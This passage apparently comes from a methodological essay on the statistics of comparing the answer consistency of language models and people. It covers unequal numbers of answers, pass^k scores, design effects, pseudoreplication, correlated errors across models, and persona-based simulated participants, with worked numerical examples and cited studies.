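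People may also have paid less attention to the instructions than the models did. Each person labelled 20 texts, plus two attention checks, with the same instructions above every one, and Li and colleagues suspect that some stopped reading them once they knew the task. A model in a fresh context processes the instructions every time. If half the participants skipped a misspelt label list after the first few texts, the measured effect of the misspellings would be smaller than their effect on people who read the list. The result would still be fair for someone choosing between human and automated labelling, because people skip instructions in real work too, but it would overstate how robustly people understand a misspelt sentence.

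The study also found that the models' labels tended to resemble people's more closely when both received the same version of the instructions. If researchers compare human answers from an old survey with a model's answers to their own rewritten version of the question, part of the difference they find may come from the rewriting.

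## Unequal numbers of answers

Many consistency scores change with the number of answers collected, even if the answerer stays the same. Li and colleagues collected ten labels per text from people and 100 from each model, which made the models look steadier than they would have with ten labels. Such imbalances are common because another answer from a model costs very little, while another human answer requires recruiting someone new or asking the same person again.

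### How the common scores behave

Suppose people and a model each answer yes to every question with probability 0.9, independently each time. Two answers to the same question would match 82% of the time, but ten answers would all match only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰). If researchers asked the people each question twice and the model ten times, and called a question consistent only when all the answers matched, the people would score 82% and the model about 35%.

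The table gives the average value of several scores for different numbers of answers. Entropy measures how evenly answers spread over the options. It equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers that are option i, so it is 0 bits if all the answers are the same and 1 bit if they split evenly between two options. The range is the highest answer minus the lowest. It requires numerical answers, so that row assumes ratings that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point.

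| Score | 2 answers | 3 answers | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers identical | 82% | 73% | 35% | almost 0% |
| Pairwise agreement | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of the commonest answer | 91% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of the commonest answer, for a fair coin | 75% | 75% | 62% | 54% |
| Entropy | 0.18 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.38 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Range of ratings | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 3.1 points | 5.0 points |

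Pairwise agreement is the only one of these scores that researchers can safely compare across different numbers of answers, and only if they don't pair any answer with itself. A common shortcut, which squares the share of each answer and adds up the squares, includes those pairs. For the answerer above, the shortcut gives 91% on average with two answers and 84% with ten. The variance of ratings is also comparable if researchers divide by one less than the number of answers, but dividing by the number itself halves the variance when there are only two.

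The share of the most common answer is almost as safe to compare when the answerer is sure, but having few answers inflates it when the answerer is unsure. A fair coin is equally likely to land on either side, but one side usually comes up more often in a short series, and the score counts that lead as consistency. People who answer three times therefore get a more inflated score than a model that answers 100 times, and the inflation is greatest for the least consistent people. The deviations that Dentella and colleagues counted are the reverse of this score, so they can only be compared between sets of ten answers. The number of answers has an even larger effect on the share of questions on which all answers match. Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs for only half of the mathematics questions, but that share would have been higher with two runs.

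Entropy estimated from only a few answers tends to be too low, because the sample will probably miss the rarer ones. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the average shortfall as about (r − 1)/(2n) nats, where r is the number of possible answers and n is the number collected, which must be large. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For two options and ten answers, the formula gives 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits, close to the true shortfall of 0.08 bits. The problem is bigger with open questions. The entropy estimated from two answers can't exceed 1 bit, even if the person could have given twenty different ones.

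In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured how using few answers affects entropy estimates for five small open models. They grouped answers by meaning, calculated the entropy from ten answers, a typical number in this research, and compared it with a reference value based on 100 answers and the model's own probabilities. The usual formula's estimates were too low on average. Their correction adapts a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. In its simplest form, if n answers fall into k meanings and f of those meanings came up only once, the estimated number of meanings is kn/(n − f). A refined version reduced the error for every model on all four sets of questions. The correction doesn't solve the problem for a typical human retest, though, because the simple formula divides by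 zero when a person gives two answers with different meanings.

### No general conversion

Converting a score for two answers into a score for ten requires data on individual questions. Suppose one answerer says yes with probability 0.9 on every question, while another always gives the same answer on 64% of questions and tosses a coin on the rest. Both have a pairwise agreement of 82%, but the chance that ten answers all match is 35% for the first and about 64% for the second.

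The same thing happens with scores for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Researchers often report the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed, written pass^k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when the success rate varies, this chance is at least as high as the average success rate to the power of k. The difference can be large. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 35%, and 0.35⁵ is only 0.5%, but the chance that five attempts at a randomly chosen task all succeed is 8%.

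If the individual answers are available, researchers can work out what fewer repeats would have shown. For a model that gave nine yeses and one no, 84 of the 120 possible groups of three answers are all yes, so its score for three matching answers is 70%. This can be compared with the score of people who answered three times.

The method becomes very erratic when the groups are almost as large as the full set. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials a pass^8 of 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight consists entirely of successes. It interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The method gets this right on average over many ten-trial tests, but any single test can only give 100%, 20%, 2.2% or 0%.

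*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) instead raises the observed success rate to the power of k, so that a few failures don't reduce the score to zero. This would give 17% for the eight successes in ten, but the method's estimates are too high on average. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, the correct score is about 17%, but estimates from ten trials would average about 29%. With either method, ten trials are too few to say much about the chance of eight successes in a row.

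### Ten answers to each exam question

Requiring all the answers to match is strict, since one different answer in ten is enough to fail. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) used a more lenient rule in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*. They asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model "sure" of its answer if at least nine of the ten were the same. The table shows the share of questions on which each of six models was sure in MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question.

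| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The larger models were much more consistent. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that the test is more likely to have been in these models' training data. All six models are now old.

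Here too, total scores stayed steady while individual answers changed. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B averaged 42.8% correct over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points, even though it was sure of just 11% of its answers. The second test, MedQA, used 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. At a temperature of 0.3, BioMistral 7B and a small Granite model from IBM each got about 37% right, but BioMistral was sure on 75% of the questions and Granite on 29%.

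Pinhanez and colleagues call their rule "0.99-consistency" because they consider it equivalent to requiring a model to give the same answer 99% of the time. But being "sure" on a question by this rule is weak evidence that a model would give the same answer 99 times in 100. A model that gives its most common answer 99% of the time will pass on more than 99% of questions, but one that does so 90% of the time will still pass on 74%, and one that does so 80% of the time will pass on 38%.

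The rule also has no good equivalent for people, who can hardly take the same exam ten times. If they took it three times, researchers might require all three answers to match. A person who picks their favourite of two options 90% of the time would pass this test on 73% of questions, almost the same as under the rule for models. A person who picks it 80% of the time would pass on 52% of questions, compared with 38% under the rule for models. The comparison would be about right for fairly consistent people and too generous to less consistent ones.

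### Probabilities and single choices

In the longer version of their study, Pinhanez and colleagues say they cut off most answers after three tokens, which was enough to show the letter of the chosen option. Repeated runs are hardly necessary for answers this short, because anyone who runs an open model can read the probability of each letter directly. Miller (2024) recommends doing so where possible in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In his example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. If researchers mark one random answer per question as right or wrong, the marks have a variance of 1/4. Two thirds of that variance comes from the random draw, so using the probabilities as marks reduces it to 1/12.

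Comparing a model's answer probabilities is a good way to measure its consistency, but researchers can't do the same with people. If a model says yes with probability 0.9 on two occasions, comparing those probabilities will show no difference. A person with the same leaning, and no memory of the first answer, would give different answers on the two occasions 18% of the time.

To compare the model with people, researchers can use its probabilities to calculate how often two single answers would differ. This expected flip rate is 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of option i, and for this model it is also 18%. Researchers can't do the reverse and work out people's probabilities from their single answers. Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve this, because their stated confidence is another answer that might be different next time.

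Setting a model's temperature to zero to get a single answer to each question changes which answers it gives. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test on which its probability of answering correctly ranges evenly from one third to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 1, it gets 67% right on average. At zero, it always gives the likelier answer, which is correct for 75% of the questions. Models that reason before they answer still need repeated runs.

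### Averages of many runs

Suppose a person and a model rate the same essay, and each one's ratings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 1 point. If each rates the essay twice, independently, the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. If a researcher instead compares the average of 100 model runs with the average of another 100, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.14 points. The model then looks ten times as consistent as the person, although its individual runs vary as much as the person's ratings.

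A majority vote has a similar effect on yes-or-no questions. A person or model that says yes with probability 0.7 gives the same answer twice 58% of the time. If each answer is instead the majority of eleven responses, two answers match 86% of the time.

Averaging can also reverse a comparison of accuracy. The expected squared error of an average of k answers is b² + s²/k, where b is the answerer's bias (how far off its answers are on average) and s is the standard deviation of its answers. Suppose a person has b = 0.5 and s = 1, and a model has b = 0.8 and s = 1. The expected squared error of a single answer is 1.25 for the person and 1.64 for the model, so the person is more accurate. But the average of 100 model runs has an expected squared error of 0.65, which is lower than the person's even though the model has the larger bias.

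Averaging scores is different from averaging answers. If researchers score each of 100 runs separately and then average the scores, they get a more precise estimate of how well a typical run does, which they can compare with the average score of people who each answered once. But *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which recommends averaging for comparisons between models, calls it "an unusual standard not available to human testing".

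Wang therefore separates the variation between runs on the same question from the variation between questions, so the figures don't depend on the number of runs. For answers marked right or wrong, the variation between runs is p(1 − p) on a question that the model gets right with probability p. This is half the chance that two runs on that question get different marks, so researchers can compare it with the results of a human retest, although people's memory of the first test can affect those results.

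Comparing a model's average with one person's answer makes sense in one case. If a product always runs its model eleven times and shows users the majority answer, that majority is the product's answer. The result then describes the product, and single runs of the model may be much less consistent.

### More runs, hardly more precision

Extra model answers do make the model's own figures more precise, but they do little for a comparison with people. If the scores have a standard deviation of s in both groups, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

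SE = √(s²/n(people) + s²/n(model))

With s = 0.3, 80 human cases and 800 model cases, the standard error is about 0.035. Increasing the model cases to 80,000 lowers it only to about 0.034, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 80 people. Keeping 800 model cases and adding 80 people instead lowers it to 0.026. This assumes that a model run counts as an independent case in the same way a person does, which is doubtful.

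By the usual standard, a study should have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as its power. This requires the difference to be about 2.8 times the standard error. With 80 people, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.09 or more, however many times the model is run. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would require at least 280 people.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of all people prefer one of two chatbots. A study that asks 100 people has a better than 80% chance of finding a significant preference, but a study that asks 25 has only about a 30% chance. The smaller study will also exaggerate any significant preference it finds for the better chatbot, because at least 18 of the 25 people (72%) have to choose it for the result to be significant. Many studies have even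 fewer people. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) reviewed 173 papers and found a median of three human evaluators per study.

Giving both sides the same questions helps somewhat. Researchers can then subtract the scores question by question, which removes differences in difficulty that affect both sides. In Miller's example with two models, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores halves the variance of the difference, as much as doubling the number of questions would. (Miller gives the reduction as a third, but by his formula the variance falls from 1/6 to 1/12.) When people are compared with a model, the benefit depends on whether the same questions are hard for both.

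### When a thousand answers are worth 122

Ten answers to the same question are not ten independent pieces of evidence about how well a model answers questions of that kind. If the question is easy, most of the ten will be right. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, apply to language models:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

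Here m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two answers to the same question. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. For a hundred questions answered ten times each, with a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 1,000 answers are as informative as about 122 independent ones. Treating them as 1,000 independent answers would make the standard error too small by a factor of √8.2, or nearly 3. More repeats would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 100/0.8 = 125 independent answers.

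Repeating a question adds less information when the answerer is more consistent. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, ρ is 1 and the tenth answer adds nothing to the first. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Related questions cause the same problem. Miller reports that DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, has a true standard error about three times as large as the simple formula gives. By my calculation, its questions provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each asked in several languages, for a total of 2,500. Its standard error is 1.88 times as large as the formula gives, so the same calculation yields about 710 independent questions. Repeating each question ten times would make the answers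 even more dependent on one another.

Miller's remedy is to average the scores for each question and then calculate the standard error from those averages. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, proposes statistical models that separate the sources of variation.

Repeats are more useful if only the questions in the test matter. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, enough runs can determine a model's average score on a fixed set of tasks as precisely as anyone wants, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about other tasks. A study of consistency also needs some repeats, because it has to compare at least two answers to the same question.

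Suppose a model's probability of saying yes is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and researchers can collect 1,000 answers. To estimate how often it says yes overall, they should ask 1,000 questions once each. To estimate its pairwise agreement, they should ask 200 to 250 questions four or five times each, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The exact split matters little here, since asking 500 questions twice gives 2.1 points and asking 100 questions ten times gives 2.0.

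### Why the human numbers stay small

Readers can allow for unequal numbers of answers only if researchers report those numbers, and they often don't. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that studies of agents too rarely report how many runs a score is based on. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use people to judge long texts written by models, found that many papers leave out important details, including who made the judgements.

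McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. It covers human baselines, the human results that researchers use to put a model's score in context. Under it, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had and what motivated them. They should also report the uncertainty of the human results, any differences between the human test and the model's, and the number of model runs. A consistency study should add how many times each person answered each question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Many of the recommended details were reported inconsistently, and a few were in none of the reports.

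Testing experts repeatedly is expensive. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues describe 15 experts with doctorates who earn $200 an hour and have eight hours for a test. If they all use the full eight hours, one round costs $24,000 before bonuses. Ten rounds would cost $240,000 and take two working weeks of each expert's time.

Some experts are also hard to recruit at any price. McCaslin and colleagues accept high costs, legal constraints and safety risks as reasons for having no human baseline. In another of their hypothetical examples, a test falls under US export controls. Only "US persons" could take it, and approval would take 6 to 12 months for each technical area.

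Even when a study has enough money and experts, people get tired. Li and colleagues suspected that some of their participants stopped reading the instructions within a set of 20 texts, and a person taking an exam for the tenth time would probably be far less careful. Fatigue can make later answers more erratic, while memory of earlier answers makes them more alike. Ten answers from one person could therefore agree as much as ten independent answers, but that agreement would not measure the same thing.

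## One model compared with many people

Suppose researchers ask 100 people to choose between A and B. Seventy would choose A every time, and the other thirty would always choose B. A model gets the same question in 100 fresh contexts and chooses A in 70 of them. Both sets of answers split 70 to 30, but every person is perfectly consistent, while two of the model's answers picked at random differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

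You can't tell how consistent people are from one answer each. All 100 people might waver as the model does, each saying A with a probability of 0.7. Or 75 of them might say A nine times in ten and the other 25 only one time in ten, which also gives 70% As on average (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). In the second case, each person would give two different answers 18% of the time if asked twice.

If pᵢ is one person's probability of saying A, and p is the average across people, then:

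p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the total variation in the pooled answers. On the right, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the within-person variation, and the variance of pᵢ is the between-person variation. For the group of 75 and 25 people, the equation is 0.21 = 0.09 + 0.12. Researchers who ask each person once learn only the total, 0.21.

The total sets an upper limit on each part, because neither part can be negative. If people answer independently each time, their average flip rate can't exceed 2p(1 − p), which is how often two different people disagree. So if two runs of a model differ more often than two people do, the model is less consistent than the average person. If they differ less often, the model may be either more or less consistent.

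The limit helps in a case from *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), where GPT-3.5's answers over 1,000 sessions of a game varied more than those of 108 people. In the game, two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Although each person answered only once, GPT-3.5 was less consistent at this game than the average person would have been, unless those people were unusually alike. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a body of research in which more capable models are more deterministic. Models more often vary less than a group of people, and then one answer per person isn't enough to tell whether the model or the average person is more consistent.

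### What each pairing can answer

Researchers can compare models with people in at least four ways. The table shows the result each would give in the example of the 100 people.

| Pairing | Question it answers | Result in the example | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's runs with one person's repeats | Which of these two is more consistent? | The model has a flip rate of 42%, the person 0% | Taking this person for people in general, or this model for all models |
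| One model's runs with many people's single answers | Does the model's spread of answers resemble the population's? | Both give 70% As | Reading disagreement between people as inconsistency within them |
| Several models with several people | With one answer each, do models agree with one another as much as people do? With repeats, are models typically more consistent? | Unknown, since there is only one model | Counting closely related models as independent |
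| One model with the average or majority of people | How close is the model to the typical human answer? | The model gives the majority's answer in 70% of runs | Treating the majority as if it were a person |

If 70% of people give the majority answer, a model that gives it in 70% of runs matches the majority as often as a randomly chosen person does, so that rate doesn't show that the model answers differently from people. A group's majority answer can also be far more consistent than its members' answers, just as the majority answer across a model's runs is more consistent than the answers from single runs.

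A pollster who wants a model to predict a survey needs only one answer from each person, and might also check whether the model's answers vary most on the questions that divide people. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) makes this kind of comparison. Several people rated each tweet on qualities such as formality, while each model rated it several times. The models' ratings varied less overall, but the study also correlates the spread of the models' ratings with the spread of people's ratings, tweet by tweet. A high correlation would mean that variation in a model's ratings helps to predict disagreement among people, but it wouldn't imply that any one person would give different ratings if asked repeatedly.

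### Thirty sessions and 108,314 people

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, compared versions of ChatGPT with one of the largest human samples in this field. Each chatbot answered a personality questionnaire and played every role in six economic games 30 times, each in a separate session. The human data came from 19,719 people who had taken the questionnaire and 88,595 who had played the games, mostly students.

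For their version of the Turing test, they repeatedly drew one choice at random from a chatbot's sessions and one from the human data, and checked which was more common among people. Averaged over the games, GPT-4's choice was more common in 45.2% of the draws and less common in 31.3%, with ties in the rest. GPT-3.5's choice was more common in 30.0% and less common in 45.3%. If both choices came from randomly chosen people, each would be the more common one equally often, so by this measure GPT-4 seemed more typically human than a random person.

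The test favors an answerer who always gives the same answer. Suppose a chatbot always says A in the opening example. Against a random person it ties 70% of the time, wins 30% and never loses, whereas two people tie 58% of the time and each win 21%. Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a chatbot that always makes the most common human choice can only win or tie. An interrogator who also knew how the chatbot behaves could use its lack of variety to identify it.

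Mei and colleagues found that chatbots' choices clustered more tightly than people's. But most people made each choice only once, so nearly all the human variation is between people, while a chatbot's variation comes from asking the same chatbot repeatedly. They therefore call the difference between the distributions "not informative", and suggest that a chatbot may vary about as much as one person would if asked repeatedly.

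Their data isn't enough to test that suggestion. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately decide whether to cooperate, 45% of people cooperated, while the two chatbots cooperated in 77% and 92% of their sessions. The chatbots' flip rates were therefore about 36% and 15%. Two different people would disagree about 50% of the time, so the average person's flip rate could be anything from 0% to 50%. Adding a million people who each played once would make the 45% more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

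Only the extreme results say much about consistency. As the player who decides how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, GPT-4 proposed an equal split in all 30 sessions, and nobody can be more consistent than that. (Thirty identical answers are still compatible with a different one in about every tenth run.)

The design is much better suited to placing a chatbot within the human range. GPT-4 scored higher on openness than 37.9% of people, and GPT-3.5 higher than only 5.0%. These are sound comparisons between a chatbot's typical score and the scores of individuals, and the difference between the two versions shows how risky it would have been to generalise from one version of ChatGPT to the next. The results from the games call for more caution because Mei and colleagues couldn't pay the chatbots and instead asked them how they would behave.

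### Counting runs as participants

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave three models a set of tests about what other people know and intend. They ran each test in 15 separate chats per model and gave it to about 50 people. Because a new chat keeps nothing from earlier ones, they counted each chat as an independent observation and described it as "a new naive participant".

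One of Strachan and colleagues' own results shows what is wrong with this description. In the faux pas test's stories, someone makes a tactless remark without knowing the relevant facts, such as calling a friend's curtains horrible when the friend has just bought them. The key question is whether the speaker knew. The model LLaMA2-70B answered it perfectly in all but one of its chats and scored significantly higher than people (p = 0.002), but the correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know. The researchers then wrote new stories, including some in which the speaker's words implied that they did know. LLaMA2-70B responded to these much as it did to stories that gave no hint either way, so the researchers concluded that its superiority was illusory and may have come from a bias towards assuming ignorance.

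All 15 chats had the same bias because the same parameters produced them. Fifteen people chosen at random would be unlikely to share a bias so completely. The significance test correctly indicated that more chats with LLaMA2-70B would also outperform people on those stories, but it was not evidence that 15 separate minds had understood them.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated answers from one source as independent. Lin distinguishes three units that researchers tend to confuse. The unit of observation is a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently, such as a session, a prompt or a model. The unit of analysis is what the conclusion is about. If researchers run each of several models 20 times and average each model's answers, they have 20 observations per model, but the unit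 of analysis is the model.

Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a study that analyses 1,000 runs of one model as 1,000 independent participants and so reports far too much certainty. The size of the error depends on what the study wants to conclude. Suppose that models' average scores on a task differ from each other with a standard deviation of b, and that the runs of any one model vary with a standard deviation of s. With m independently chosen models and n runs of each, the standard error of the estimated average for models in general is:

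SE = √(b²/m + s²/(m × n))

Suppose the standard deviation is b = 0.1 between models and s = 0.3 between runs of the same model. If researchers run one model 1,000 times and treat the runs as independent participants, they get a standard error of 0.3/√1,000, or about 0.009. That is correct for a claim about this model on this task. For a claim about models in general, the standard error is 0.10, over ten times as large, and more runs of the same model can't bring it below that. Running ten models 100 times each uses the same number of runs and lowers it to 0.033. Researchers who test only one model also can't estimate b, so they can't calculate how uncertain the general claim is.

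Similarly, a thousand repeated answers from one person would reveal a lot about that person but very little about anyone else, and few researchers would think otherwise.

Lin suggests testing at least about 20 AI models to get stable estimates from multilevel modeling, the usual statistical method for data with several layers. He advises treating results from fewer than five as descriptions of the models tested. By that standard, most comparisons between people and models in this field, including those by Mei and colleagues and by Strachan and colleagues, are descriptions of particular models. That is fine if the conclusions name the models.

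### Neither a participant nor a population

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin argues that a model is neither an individual participant, whose repeated answers researchers can average, nor a population of individuals who vary independently. Runs in fresh contexts may be independent draws from one model's distribution, but they lack the separate histories that make people differ.

With a fixed prompt, a model looks rather like a single participant. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 70B to read 60 sentences and rate the ability of the person in each from 1 to 5. Half of the sentences contained "even", as in "even Mike can bake a cake", and half contained "only". Llama rated each sentence 20 times in each of four layouts of the scale, at a temperature of 1. It gave every "only" sentence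 a 5 in every run, while people averaged 4.31. Its answers still hardly varied when Brousse and Radpour raised the temperature as high as 2 for some of the sentences.

They conclude that runs of a model vary around one fixed judgement, whereas variation across people reflects real differences in interpretation. The evidence for the claim about the model is good, but single ratings can't fully support the claim about people, because someone who gave a sentence a 4 might have given it a 5 an hour later. Schröder and colleagues also found a larger spread across people than across runs, and the same doubt applies there.

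The same model can express quite different views when the prompt changes, though. For this reason, Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, opposes the idea that a model can stand for only one participant. A model can answer as a teenager in one context and a pensioner in the next, while a person's range is much narrower. So it seems best to judge what a set of runs represents by what changed between them. If only the random draw changed, the runs resemble repeated answers from one respondent, but if the prompt changed too, they may resemble answers from different respondents.

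### Looking for a population of models

To claim that models in general are less consistent than people, researchers need a population of models to sample from, and the obvious choice is the products people use. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers behind the ChatGPT study, had five families of chatbots play the same kind of economic games. Schröder and colleagues found that different models gave very different answers to new questions, so one product can't stand in for the rest.

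But products are also related to one another, since their developers use overlapping text from the internet and similar training methods. Shared mistakes are better evidence of this than shared correct answers, which two independent experts would also give. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using one collection of 349 models and another of 71. Two models that picked wrong options at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time, whereas two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models that had the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, which makes it harder to build a varied sample from the best products.

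Models from rival companies may share mistakes as well. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looks at 46 difficult science questions that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models each answered repeatedly. All four models got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each usually gave it in most of its runs, so repeating the question would have made the mistake look like a firm and widely held view. With so few questions, the result could be chance, and some questions may have faulty answer keys.

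Repeated runs allow a finer measure of shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) pairs every run of one model with every run of another, and divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one model is wrong. Suppose one model gives the wrong answer C in three of five runs, another gives it in four of five, and both are otherwise right. Of the 25 pairs of runs, 12 share the wrong answer and 2 are both right, so the score is 12/23, or 52%. The study compares these scores with those expected from the two models' error rates and from how often the other models choose matching wrong answers. This comparison identifies pairs of models that are unusually alike, but it would miss a misconception common to every model, because that would raise the expected score too.

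Combining estimates from many models helps less when the models share errors. The design effect applies here too. If 20 models each estimate a number and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 20 estimates give about as much information as two independent ones. Lin cites an experiment in which simulated participants failed to show the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's guesses to average out close to the truth, because their errors weren't independent.

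People aren't fully independent either, because they share schools, newspapers and languages. A class of economics students also doesn't represent people in general. But a researcher can define a human population, such as the adults of one country, and draw people from it at random. There is no agreed list of models to draw from, and it isn't clear whether a model with a hundred million users should count the same as one that a few hobbyists have downloaded.

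When researchers do compare several models with several people, the models are usually more alike than the people. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) reports that answers to creativity tests, such as thinking of uses for an object, varied less across models than across people. The difference remained when the analysis included only one-word answers, so shared habits of phrasing don't explain it. This finding is about how similar models are to each other and doesn't show how consistent each model is.

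Large numbers of runs can also make trivial differences between models look important. In the trust games of *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), players decided how much money to hand to a partner. The study had 492 observations from 82 people and 630 to 700 from each of three models. In the one-shot game, the models' opening moves differed slightly but consistently from one another, but didn't differ significantly from people's. The human standard deviation was twice that of any model, and a wide spread makes a difference harder to detect, so this result doesn't show that each model was closer to people than to the other models. The human spread also includes differences between the 82 people, while each model's includes only differences between its own runs.

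A developer could create a purer population by training copies of a model on the same data with the same method, starting each from different random numbers. Differences between the copies would show how much of a model's behaviour is due to luck in training. The copies would be close to ideal for testing a claim about one training recipe, since each is an independent attempt at it. But because they all share that recipe, they would be little better than a single product for testing a claim about models in general. Researchers can afford to do this with small models, but training a leading model dozens of times would cost far too much.

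### Personas as stand-ins for people

The easiest way to simulate a population with one model is to give it many descriptions of people to imitate. A prompt might specify a person's age, gender and education, or include a real person's interview and earlier survey answers to create what researchers call a digital twin.

A model's training data contain the words of a vast number of people. If a prompt can call up the right part of that material, one model could represent many viewpoints, including those of people whom researchers can rarely recruit, such as executives. Lin describes an experiment in which GPT-4, playing adults from the United States and South Korea, reproduced known personality differences between the two countries, while GPT-3.5 showed no clear pattern.

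The most impressive evidence comes from digital twins. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that based twins on long interviews with 1,000 people. The twins reproduced people's answers to a large American social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. In another study, twins reached 88% on behavioural economics experiments.

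These scores account for human inconsistency, which few comparisons do. If people repeat 80% of their answers after two weeks, a twin that matches 68% of the original answers scores 68/80, or 85%. People who remember their answers at the retest make the twins look worse, and people who have changed their minds make them look better. A bigger problem is that a high score doesn't require any diversity. In the example of the 100 people, twins that all say A would match 70 people and score 70%, despite showing none of the disagreement.

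Simulated people do tend to be too alike. Hullman and colleagues list several studies in which models' answers had a lower variance than people's. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested this with a task in which participants list words that begin with a given letter. It divides the number of different words in a group's lists by the total number of words, and every set of simulated participants scored well below people. The most varied set came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a ratio of 0.13, and newer Claude models repeated themselves more. (This ratio falls as lists get longer, so it is only a fair comparison when the groups produce similar numbers of words.)

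When a model's answers hardly vary, even a tiny difference between two conditions passes a significance test, so a simulated experiment can show effects that aren't there. Hullman and colleagues cite a project that reran 156 psychology and management experiments with models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people.

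Varying the prompts may not solve the problem, because it can add the wrong kind of variety. Models given a demographic identity tend to describe the group as outsiders imagine it, and they are less consistent when a persona's opinions don't fit the stereotype, as with a conservative who welcomes immigration. Lin objects that a label like "Black woman" treats a group as uniform, and suggests fuller descriptions, such as a young entrepreneur from Atlanta who cares about sustainable fashion. But then whoever writes the prompt decides which parts of a person's life matter, so the differences between personas partly reflect the writer's assumptions.

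Errors that depend on the persona are especially harmful. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a study of how political affiliation affects donations. If the model slightly overestimates what one party's supporters give and underestimates what the other's give, the errors can cancel out in the overall average but still distort the difference the study is meant to measure. They also cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

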